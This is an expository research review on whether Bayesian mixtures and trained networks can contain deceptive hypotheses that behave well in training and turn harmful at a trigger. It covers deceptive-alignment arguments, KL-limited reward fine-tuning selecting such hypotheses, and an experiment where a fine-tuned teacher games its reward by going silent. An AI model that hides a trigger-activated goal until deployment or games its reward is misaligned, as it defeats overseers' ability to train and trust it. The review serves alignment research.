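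Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, use long continuations to estimate the prior and posterior that a transformer acts on. They have a transformer trained on coins of every bias continue a sequence of tosses many times, and record the frequency of heads in each completed sequence. If the order of tosses carries no information for the network, these frequencies are samples from its posterior over coins. Starting from an empty context gives samples from its prior. The estimated prior and posterior both came close to the exact distributions. This method gives more information than a single prediction because, as they point out, different priors and posteriors can produce identical predictions.

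This method would be hard to use on a deceptive hypothesis, however. A hypothesis with a weight of 2^−20 would show up in about one continuation in a million, and even those continuations would look benign unless they contained a trigger. The behaviour of a deceptive source also depends on order, since it changes after the trigger.

A network's effective weights can also vary between histories in ways that no prior would produce. In a real mixture, the odds between two hypotheses change only when the hypotheses give different probabilities to what happens. A network's effective weight might be 0.296 at one trigger and zero at another, although the two hypotheses predict everything before either trigger equally well. Some answers match no mixture. The 0.005 in the table would need a negative weight, because every mixture of the two hypotheses lies between 0.01 and 0.99.

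We can put an upper limit on a hypothesis's weight without listing every alternative. If a source gives the actual sequence a probability of 1, a mixture with weight w on that source gives the sequence a probability of at least w. A predictor that loses L bits on the sequence gave it a probability of 2^(−L), so it cannot match a mixture in which w is larger than that. Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, applied this idea to language models that predicted the outputs of short programs. In 86.7% of 23,998 trajectories, the loss exceeded 10 bits, so the true continuation's weight was below 1 in 1,024. This limit is weak because uniform guessing among the three possible symbols would lose 11 bits in seven predictions. No finite trajectory can exclude every mixture, because a smaller weight always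 allows a larger loss.

### How optimisation can exploit a small weight

If the exact mixture generates its own continuations, a deceptive hypothesis of weight 2^−20 can raise the chance of any outcome by at most about one in a million. This bound no longer holds if a second process searches for high-reward continuations.

Developers often fine-tune a language model with reinforcement learning to produce outputs with higher reward, and they limit its KL divergence from the original predictor to keep it from changing too much. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues apply the inequality behind the mixture's guarantee to the twin instead of the benign source. If the twin has weight 2^−20, a policy that follows the twin exactly has a total divergence of at most 13.9 nats from the mixture. A limit of 14 nats over the policy's whole lifetime would therefore allow the policy to switch completely to the deceptive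 hypothesis at the first trigger.

Another experiment used Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model, to write the student's lines in a conversation, while a policy fine-tuned from the same model wrote the teacher's. The reward was higher when the student's replies sounded positive, and an empty reply counted as neutral. When the policy could diverge from the original model by 20 nats per 256-token conversation, it learned to say nothing as the teacher, after which the student mostly said nothing either. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, because the original model then assigned high probability to further silence. A second language model rated the original teacher better in 88.7% of comparisons.

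With a limit of 10 nats, the policy was also often silent. This suggests that the original model gave such conversations a probability of at least 1 in 22,000, very roughly. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues doubt that the teacher is this silent in even one of every 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the model effectively gave this behaviour more weight than its frequency in the data. But they did not measure that frequency, and a silent teacher is unhelpful rather than deceptive.

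### Asking for help when hypotheses disagree

If the weights are unreliable, a predictor could avoid averaging over the hypotheses at all. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, propose an imitator that learns from a human demonstrator and keeps a posterior over models of that person. At each step it works as follows:

1. It ranks the models by posterior weight and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all heavier models.
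2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
3. It uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator.

In the central example, if the imitator keeps both hypotheses, it takes the harmful action and the safe one with probability 0.01 each and asks for help 98% of the time. As long as the imitator keeps the true model of the demonstrator, it is never more likely to choose a given action itself than the demonstrator would be. For the imitator to keep the true model throughout with a probability of at least 99%, α must be below 1% of that model's prior weight.

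In a toy test with about half a million models, the imitator recommended restaurants to a travel agency's fussy clients. It made about 487 queries in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and none of the clients left. None of the models was deceptive. According to the 2024 paper, nobody knows how to approximate the method for large networks.

The number of questions again depends on the prior odds. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the 2021 online discussion of the method, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy sketched an algorithm for deterministic demonstrators. Apart from a logarithmic term, the number of questions it needs is roughly the harmful hypotheses' total prior weight divided by the true hypothesis's prior weight. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, accepted the sketch but thought there was a significant chance that this ratio is 2^100 or more, which would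 make the method useless.

### A deceptive hypothesis and a deceptive network

Christiano also compared training a neural network to searching for the single most probable hypothesis, rather than averaging over all of them. This suggests a second way deception could arise. In the case discussed so far, the network combines the deceptive hypothesis's predictions with those of many others. But the whole network could also be the deceptive function. It would then match the mixture predictor on every training history and give the harmful action a probability of 0.99 at a trigger, with no benign hypothesis to lower that probability.

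Training can produce a deceptive network even if the intended prior gives deceptive sources no weight. A benign network and a deceptive one may fit the training set equally well. The data then leave the odds between them unchanged, as they do for two sources, so the odds come from the inductive bias rather than the intended prior. If the bias produced a deceptive network in 30 of 100 training runs, the average output at the trigger would be about 0.30, although 70 of the networks would output 0.01 and 30 would output 0.99.

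Relying on a single hypothesis can be much worse than averaging. In the same discussion, Michael Cohen noted that the error bound for a full Bayesian mixture depends on the logarithm of the true hypothesis's weight, while the bound for following the most probable hypothesis depends on the inverse of that weight. For example, there might be 2^20 equally weighted deterministic hypotheses, of which one is true and each of the others makes a single wrong prediction, all at different steps. A predictor that follows one surviving hypothesis at a time could be wrong about a million times if it always picks the one about to fail. When k hypotheses remain and one of them fails, the mixture puts only 1/k of its weight on the wrong token, and its total log loss is exactly ln(2^20), or about 13.9 nats. A network whose training has ended is in an even worse position, because it keeps computing the same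 function after a mistake.

A network that answers 0.99 at a single history could be deceptive in either of two ways. It might be a mixture that gives the deceptive hypothesis nearly all the weight, or it might compute the deceptive function directly. If the context then shows the safe action several times in similar situations, each instance lowers the mixture's odds on the deceptive hypothesis by a factor of 99, while the deceptive function can keep answering 0.99.

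The possible remedies differ too. Changing the intended prior, or asking for help when sources disagree, reduces the influence of a deceptive source within a mixture. These remedies may not affect a network that is deceptive as a whole, because it may not represent the benign alternative at the trigger or ask for help there. Comparing separately trained networks could expose the deception, but only if some of them are benign. Whether any are benign depends on whether the inductive bias favours deceptive functions, which researchers dispute.

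## Whether a network's own bias favours deceptive hypotheses

A benign network and a deceptive one that agree on every training history fit the training data equally well, so the inductive bias determines which one training produces. Researchers disagree about which one it favours. Most of their arguments replace this bias with a prior that gives a program of K bits a weight of about 2^(−K), because program lengths are easier to reason about than gradient descent. They therefore dispute both whether deceptive programs are shorter than benign ones and whether networks tend to learn the functions that short programs compute.

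### Harmful weight against true weight

Kosoy's algorithm from *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* shows why the ratio of these weights matters. Let M be the combined prior weight of all harmful hypotheses and T a lower limit on the weight of the true one. The algorithm imitates a demonstrator who always chooses between two actions. It begins by discarding every hypothesis lighter than T, and then repeats three steps:

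1. It adds up the weight of the surviving hypotheses behind each action.
2. If one action leads by more than M, or if no survivor predicts the other action, it takes the leading action.
3. Otherwise it asks the demonstrator and drops the hypotheses that predicted wrongly.

Harmful hypotheses cannot produce a lead of more than M by themselves, so an action with a larger lead must also have support from benign hypotheses. While the surviving weight is far above M, the algorithm makes a query only when the two sides are nearly equal, and each answer removes about half the weight. Reducing the weight to about M therefore takes roughly log₂(1/M) queries. After that, an answer may remove only one hypothesis. Each hypothesis weighs at least T, so up to about M/T more queries can follow. If M is 1/1,000 and T is 2^−30, the first stage takes about 10 queries and the second could take about a million.

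Christiano worries that a deceptive hypothesis might have 2^100 or more times the prior weight of the intended one, because the hypotheses are so long. If they are a trillion bits long, he would not be surprised if the intended one needed 100 more bits than an effective deceptive one. That is a difference of one part in ten billion, but each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight, so the deceptive one's weight would be about 10^30 times as large.

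Cohen replied that the algorithm needs only one question to refute a deceptive hypothesis, however much prior weight it has. Christiano answered that if a deceptive program is at least 100 bits shorter than the intended one, adding 100 arbitrary bits to it gives about 2^100 deceptive programs no longer than the intended one. Their number matters only if the added bits change when the programs err, because otherwise one answer refutes them all. Cohen also expected many deceptive hypotheses to err at the same favourable moments, while Christiano doubted that competent ones would err when the algorithm was likely to ask a question.

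For a network that ends up computing one function, the padded programs add little. Each has 2^−100 of the short program's weight, so together they weigh about as much as the short program. Counting them doubles the deceptive total, but the factor of 2^100 is present without them. The argument depends mainly on the 100-bit difference, which Christiano offered as a possibility while describing himself as agnostic.

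### Whether training approximates Bayesian inference

A full mixture's error bound grows with the logarithm of 1/T. The bound for a predictor that follows only the most probable hypothesis grows with 1/T itself, because the predictor may have to rule out the truth's rivals one at a time. In the discussion, Cohen called that worst case preposterous for ordinary hypotheses. He said that most hypotheses with more prior weight than the truth are wrong about the next paragraph of text, and he expected at least half of them to fail on the first observation. If every observation refuted half of the remaining rivals, a million would be eliminated after about 20 observations. The worst case requires each rival to predict correctly except at one moment, different for each rival, which is how a deceptive hypothesis behaves. The 1/T bound may therefore matter for a single-hypothesis learner mainly when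 the rivals include deceptive hypotheses.

It therefore matters whether training resembles a mixture of hypotheses or a search for one. Evan Hubinger coined the term *inner alignment* for the problem of getting a trained network to pursue the objective it was trained on. He first objected that Cohen and his co-authors had assumed this problem away by describing a perfect Bayesian. He withdrew the objection once he understood that the Bayesian updating represents the training process, which can select a deceptive hypothesis. But he still thought most of the danger came from the differences between gradient descent and Bayesian updating. He argued that gradient descent is a local search, so it finds whichever well-performing function is easiest to reach and keeps no record of the alternatives.

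Kosoy disagreed that there is a sharp divide. She expects any effective learning algorithm to approximate Bayesian inference, in the sense that the number of examples it needs obeys a good bound under some sufficiently rich prior. Hubinger agreed that gradient descent must be doing something approximately Bayesian, but not that it therefore inherits the error bounds. He seems to be right about the bounds, because Kosoy's sense of approximation concerns how much data a learner needs to predict well, and a network with almost perfect average loss can still be wrong thousands of times in a row on a rare source.

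Kosoy suggested recovering some of the missing alternatives by training several networks from different random starts and checking whether they agree. Hubinger answered that networks from the same training procedure behave very similarly, and more so as they grow. Earlier experiments partly support both. Müller and colleagues' 100 small networks disagreed in the gap between their training inputs, so comparing them would have revealed the uncertainty there. But their eight best transformers all exaggerated the same waves, so comparing them would not have revealed the exaggeration.

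Another of Kosoy's proposals is to train the network on artificial worlds sampled from a simplicity prior, and reward it for predicting well or asking for help when unsure. If the real world behaves like one more sample from that prior, a history contains no evidence that training is over. Tests on n such worlds, each as long as the planned deployment, would then reduce the chance of failure to around 1/n.

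Hubinger replied that useful systems need real data, which reveal a great deal about the date and the situation. His example of a trigger was the factors of RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number published as a challenge to code-breakers. Until someone can factor it, no training history can include its factors, although a network could check them with one multiplication. Hubinger eventually agreed that the difficulty lay in assuming that the real world is a sample from the training prior, and he doubted that this assumption would hold in practice.

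### The argument from simple goals

When Kosoy asked for a mathematical model of why deception might be easier to find than honesty, Hubinger gave one with two agents. Both choose the action a with the highest expected utility,

E[ Σᵢ U(sᵢ) | a ],

where the sᵢ are the states that follow. They share the same search procedure and the same knowledge, and differ only in the utility function U. Their program lengths therefore differ by about

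K(benign) − K(deceptive) ≈ K(U_benign) − K(U_deceptive).

The benign agent behaves well in training because its utility function contains the designers' whole objective, which is likely to be complicated. The deceptive agent behaves well because good behaviour now lets it pursue its own goal later, and this works for almost any goal, including very simple ones. If the designers' objective took 500 bits and the simplest deceptive goal took 50, the program-length prior would favour deception by a factor of 2^450. This is a counting argument as well as a simplicity argument, because only a few of the many goals that can produce good training behaviour do so honestly.

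The argument depends heavily on the assumption that both candidates are planners with goals. A network can imitate people without containing the designers' objective or any other, by calculating what a person would do next and outputting that. Cohen compared such a predictor with the deceptive agent. To pass for human in training, the agent must also work out what a person would do, and it must then decide when and how to deviate. The part that predicts people should be a simpler program than the whole agent, so Cohen's best guess was that the intended hypothesis needs fewer bits than a deceptive one.

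But something a program computes can take more bits to write down than the program itself. A table of the first million digits of π takes about 3.3 million bits, while a program that computes the table and then looks up digits in it may need only a few thousand. Christiano raised the possibility that a short program could similarly reason its way to a detailed model of human behaviour that would take far more bits to write down directly.

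With π, one can keep the short calculation and discard anything added to it. Cohen's argument depends on the same step working for a deceptive agent's reasoning about people, and Christiano considered whether it does to be the real question. If the step always worked, the simplest hypothesis that fits the data would be benign, and choosing it would solve the problem. Cohen said this was his main view and that he studied inner alignment in case it was wrong. Christiano thought it was clearly wrong for very large searches over programs and probably wrong for smaller ones.

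No known method proves that a deceptive optimiser must be even one bit longer than a benign predictor. Human text is full of people who have goals, make plans and sometimes deceive each other, so a good predictor of it already has to represent all of this. A deceptive optimiser, which needs a goal and a planner as well as a model of the world, could reuse that machinery and would need extra code only to connect it to the output.

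### The case that imitation is safe

Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an imitator that took control and let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation of a human. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. They conclude that anyone who predicts this outcome should have to justify every step of their argument. This burden of proof is reasonable, but it relies on the imitation being good when the imitator could take control, which a low average loss does not guarantee.

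Cohen and Hutter address that possibility in their reply to the deceptive-alignment argument. The argument goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019), whose examples concern reinforcement learning. Cohen and Hutter restate it for imitators. In their version, part of the network is a planner, or subagent, with a goal. The subagent correctly believes that it is part of a program on a computer on Earth, that its outputs in training affect how its parameters change, and that its outputs in deployment will affect the world. It therefore imitates people well until training ends.

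They first dispute that such beliefs would arise. A subagent develops only because it helps the network predict, and each prediction is a short calculation that ends when the output appears. Nothing in training shows the subagent's choices affecting anything outside that calculation. The subagent needs to know a lot about the world to predict people, but it doesn't need a model of its own influence. Adding that model, or a belief about which part of the world the subagent is, makes the program longer, so the deceptive network is less simple than it looked.

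This objection is stronger for a network trained only on records of human behaviour than for one whose outputs have had visible consequences during training. It also does not cover deceptive functions that involve no planning. A network might respond harmfully to some trigger because of how it extrapolates, without any beliefs about training. But then there would be no particular reason for the harmful responses to come at the most damaging moments.

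Their other objection is that gradient descent would gradually remove the subagent. The network must contain a part that works out what a person would do, and in training the subagent only approves that part's output, so a constant "yes" would do the same job. The subagent's parameters would be more useful for something else, such as recognising exceptions, and training would gradually convert them. The subagent could not prevent this by choosing its outputs cleverly, because it can only approve or not approve, which gives it almost no control over a gradient with a very large number of components.

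Cohen and Hutter expect that if the same parameters serve both the imitation and the decision to imitate, the ability to make that decision will decay. They compare this to a network that learns to identify the subjects of images and the performers in audio files. If designers stop training it on audio, further training on images will degrade its ability to identify performers.

How fast this happens depends on the architecture, and they say the argument is not conclusive. A gradient step changes a parameter only if the parameter affects the loss on training histories. If the machinery for a trigger does not affect that loss, only weight decay or a competing use of the same parameters will remove it. The machinery's decay also need not end in benign behaviour. Training on images makes the network worse at audio, but it does not determine which wrong names it will then give.

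### Why a perfect imitator would not be enough

Cohen and colleagues argue that a danger would remain even if a network followed its intended prior exactly and its own bias therefore did not matter. When a situation is new, the demonstrators' past actions are weak evidence of what they would do, so a careful Bayesian imitator must give some probability to actions they would never take. If its prior favours short programs, it will need especially strong evidence to rule out simple actions. Policies that come close to the highest possible reward can have short descriptions, such as "search for whatever maximises this quantity", so the imitator cannot rule them out.

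The training objective does not prevent this, because KL divergence is not symmetric. Suppose the demonstrators would never take a certain harmful action and the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. This error adds only 0.01 nats to the imitator's expected loss. A policy that takes the action half the time diverges from the imitator by 1.6 nats, which a moderate limit would allow, but its divergence from the demonstrators is infinite. Limiting a policy's divergence from the imitator therefore does not limit its divergence from the demonstrators.

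Cohen and colleagues use their twins to prove a theorem that extends this to whole sequences of actions. The theorem's bound on the divergence does not depend on how safe the demonstrators are. Cohen and colleagues conclude that designers who intend to fine-tune an imitator for reward should not aim for ideal Bayesian imitation.

David Krueger raised the worry in 2019 that an imitator might learn "achieve X optimally" instead of "achieve X as a human would", because the first idea is simpler. Cohen and Hutter reply that a hypothesis with human behaviour in most contexts and optimal behaviour in a few special ones would be curiously cumbersome. This appears to conflict with their 2024 theorem, which depends on exactly such hypotheses. The two claims are compatible, because a cumbersome hypothesis has less weight, but not zero weight. An imitator that generates its own text will rarely follow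 a hypothesis with a weight of 2^−20, but fine-tuning for reward can select it.

The experiment with Mixtral supports part of this account. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversations but kept the same total limit on divergence, the fine-tuned teacher was silent about as often as before with a limit of 10 nats and more often with 20. Most of the divergence from switching to silence comes at the start, so a lower average divergence per token gave no extra protection. The judging model rated the original teacher more complex and less predictable than the 20-nat version in 96% of comparisons, and than the 10-nat version in 71%. But silence is simple for reasons unrelated to the reward, so, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment does not confirm that reward-maximising policies are simple.

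### Description length

Hubinger's model and Christiano's example of a program that derives human behaviour both suggest that a preference for short programs gives deceptive hypotheses more weight. Christiano has another argument, which he considers possibly rather than probably correct for the AI systems that people will actually build. To predict a stream of data, a program must describe a world and also specify where in that world the data come from, which can take many bits. Intelligent beings in another, very simple world might guess that predictors are used for important decisions, and deliberately produce data resembling those decisions. A program that simulates these beings would predict well until they inserted an error to gain influence over the predictor's users.

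Suppose, for illustration, that picking out one location in our world takes 200 bits, but picking out one of the important locations takes only 120. Any program that can define "important" in fewer than 80 bits then saves bits overall. Cohen and Hutter point out that the beings need some rule for choosing important locations, and that a program could apply this rule directly and omit the beings. If the rule takes 30 bits to define directly, the benign program needs 150 in total. A deceptive program has to produce the same rule by describing a world in which such beings arise, decide to apply it and later insert an error.

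Cohen and Hutter argue that this description is longer, because intelligence alone would not lead the beings to do this. The scheme is somewhat impractical and its payoff extremely abstract, so the beings would also have to be untroubled by the resources it takes and by having no way to check whether it worked. They add that if such an explanation were simpler, people should also believe it about their own lifetime of observations. Christiano's remark in the 2021 discussion that simple consequentialists would take over simple physics suggests the opposite, since a world with very short laws might produce such beings without lengthening the description. In the same discussion, Kosoy came to think that a simulation hypothesis could save many bits in this way. She proposed a prior that would remove the advantage by giving every hypothesis a generous number of bits for describing locations that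 don't count towards its length. Christiano feared that an attacker could exploit any remaining flaw in such a prior.

Both sides are estimating the lengths of programs that nobody can write, and neither the 2021 discussion nor Cohen and Hutter's work includes an experiment. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether a preference for short programs raises or lowers the weight of deceptive hypotheses.

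### Speed

A preference for fast programs seems to count against deception, because a deceptive planner must work out each time that it should behave well for now. Hubinger stressed that this reasoning happens when the network runs and is not stored in its parameters. This keeps the program short but makes it slow. A program that derives human behaviour from a short starting point is even slower, while a benign predictor can store the results and look them up.

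How much this helps depends on how heavily running time is penalised. One common penalty is a program's length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time. Being a thousand times slower then adds only about 10 bits, so a deceptive program that is that much slower but 100 bits shorter would still be ahead by about 90. A fixed limit on running time is much stricter, since it excludes slow programs whatever their length.

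Transformers are closer to having a fixed limit on how much they can plan before an output, because each token passes through the same number of layers. Models that write out their reasoning before answering are less restricted, since each written step gives them another pass through the layers.

Favouring speed can also favour unintended hypotheses. If the designers' full objective takes a long time to evaluate, a time limit favours a goal that is faster to evaluate and usually, but not always, gives the same answers. A rule such as "if this phrase appears, do that" is both short and fast. Time pressure therefore lowers the weight of elaborate deceptive planning but does little to lower the weight of simple triggers.

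### Neural simplicity

Program length poorly describes the simplicity biases of neural networks. Some researchers argue that networks generalise well because they roughly favour short programs, but Cohen and colleagues do not assume that results about program length carry over to networks. In Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments with small transformers, an unmodified penalty on program length was far too strong to explain when the networks switched from one predictor to another. If the same held for deception, a hypothesis that was 100 bits shorter would be favoured by much less than a factor of 2^100.

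The ways smaller networks extrapolate mostly favour benign behaviour after a rare trigger. If a network copies the nearest training example, it behaves benignly because all the training examples are benign. If it reverts to a constant output, that output is close to the training average, which is also benign. A network biased towards low sensitivity to its input is less likely to learn a function in which one added token raises the probability of a harmful action from 0.01 to 0.99.

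These patterns are less reassuring about triggers that depend on a broad feature of the history. Suppose a network computes an internal estimate of how much its input differs from typical training text, and a harmful output becomes more probable as the estimate rises. Even if that probability barely increases over the training range, linear extrapolation could still produce harmful behaviour far outside the range, with no sudden jump. Low sensitivity is not guaranteed either, since Qwen3-4B switched fairly abruptly between two instructions. None of the experiments behind these patterns included a deceptive alternative, so they are only indirect evidence that neural simplicity lowers the weight of narrow triggers, and they provide little evidence about planners.

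### Measuring the bias directly

Researchers disagree about what share of training runs produce a deceptive network, and they could estimate this share in a small setting. They would choose data that a benign rule and a harmful rule fit equally well, train many networks from different random starts, and test each one on the trigger. If none of 100 independent runs followed the harmful rule, its share would be below about 3% with 95% confidence. Showing that the share is below one in a million would take about 3 million runs with the same result. The test also works only for triggers that the researchers can produce, which excludes the factors of RSA-2048.

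The same set-up could also test whether networks follow the program-length prior, as most of the arguments above assume. The researchers would shorten the harmful rule one bit at a time and leave the benign rule unchanged. If the assumption holds, the harmful rule's share should double with each bit removed, as long as the share is small. A much slower increase would mean that arguments about 100 bits are weak evidence about what networks learn.
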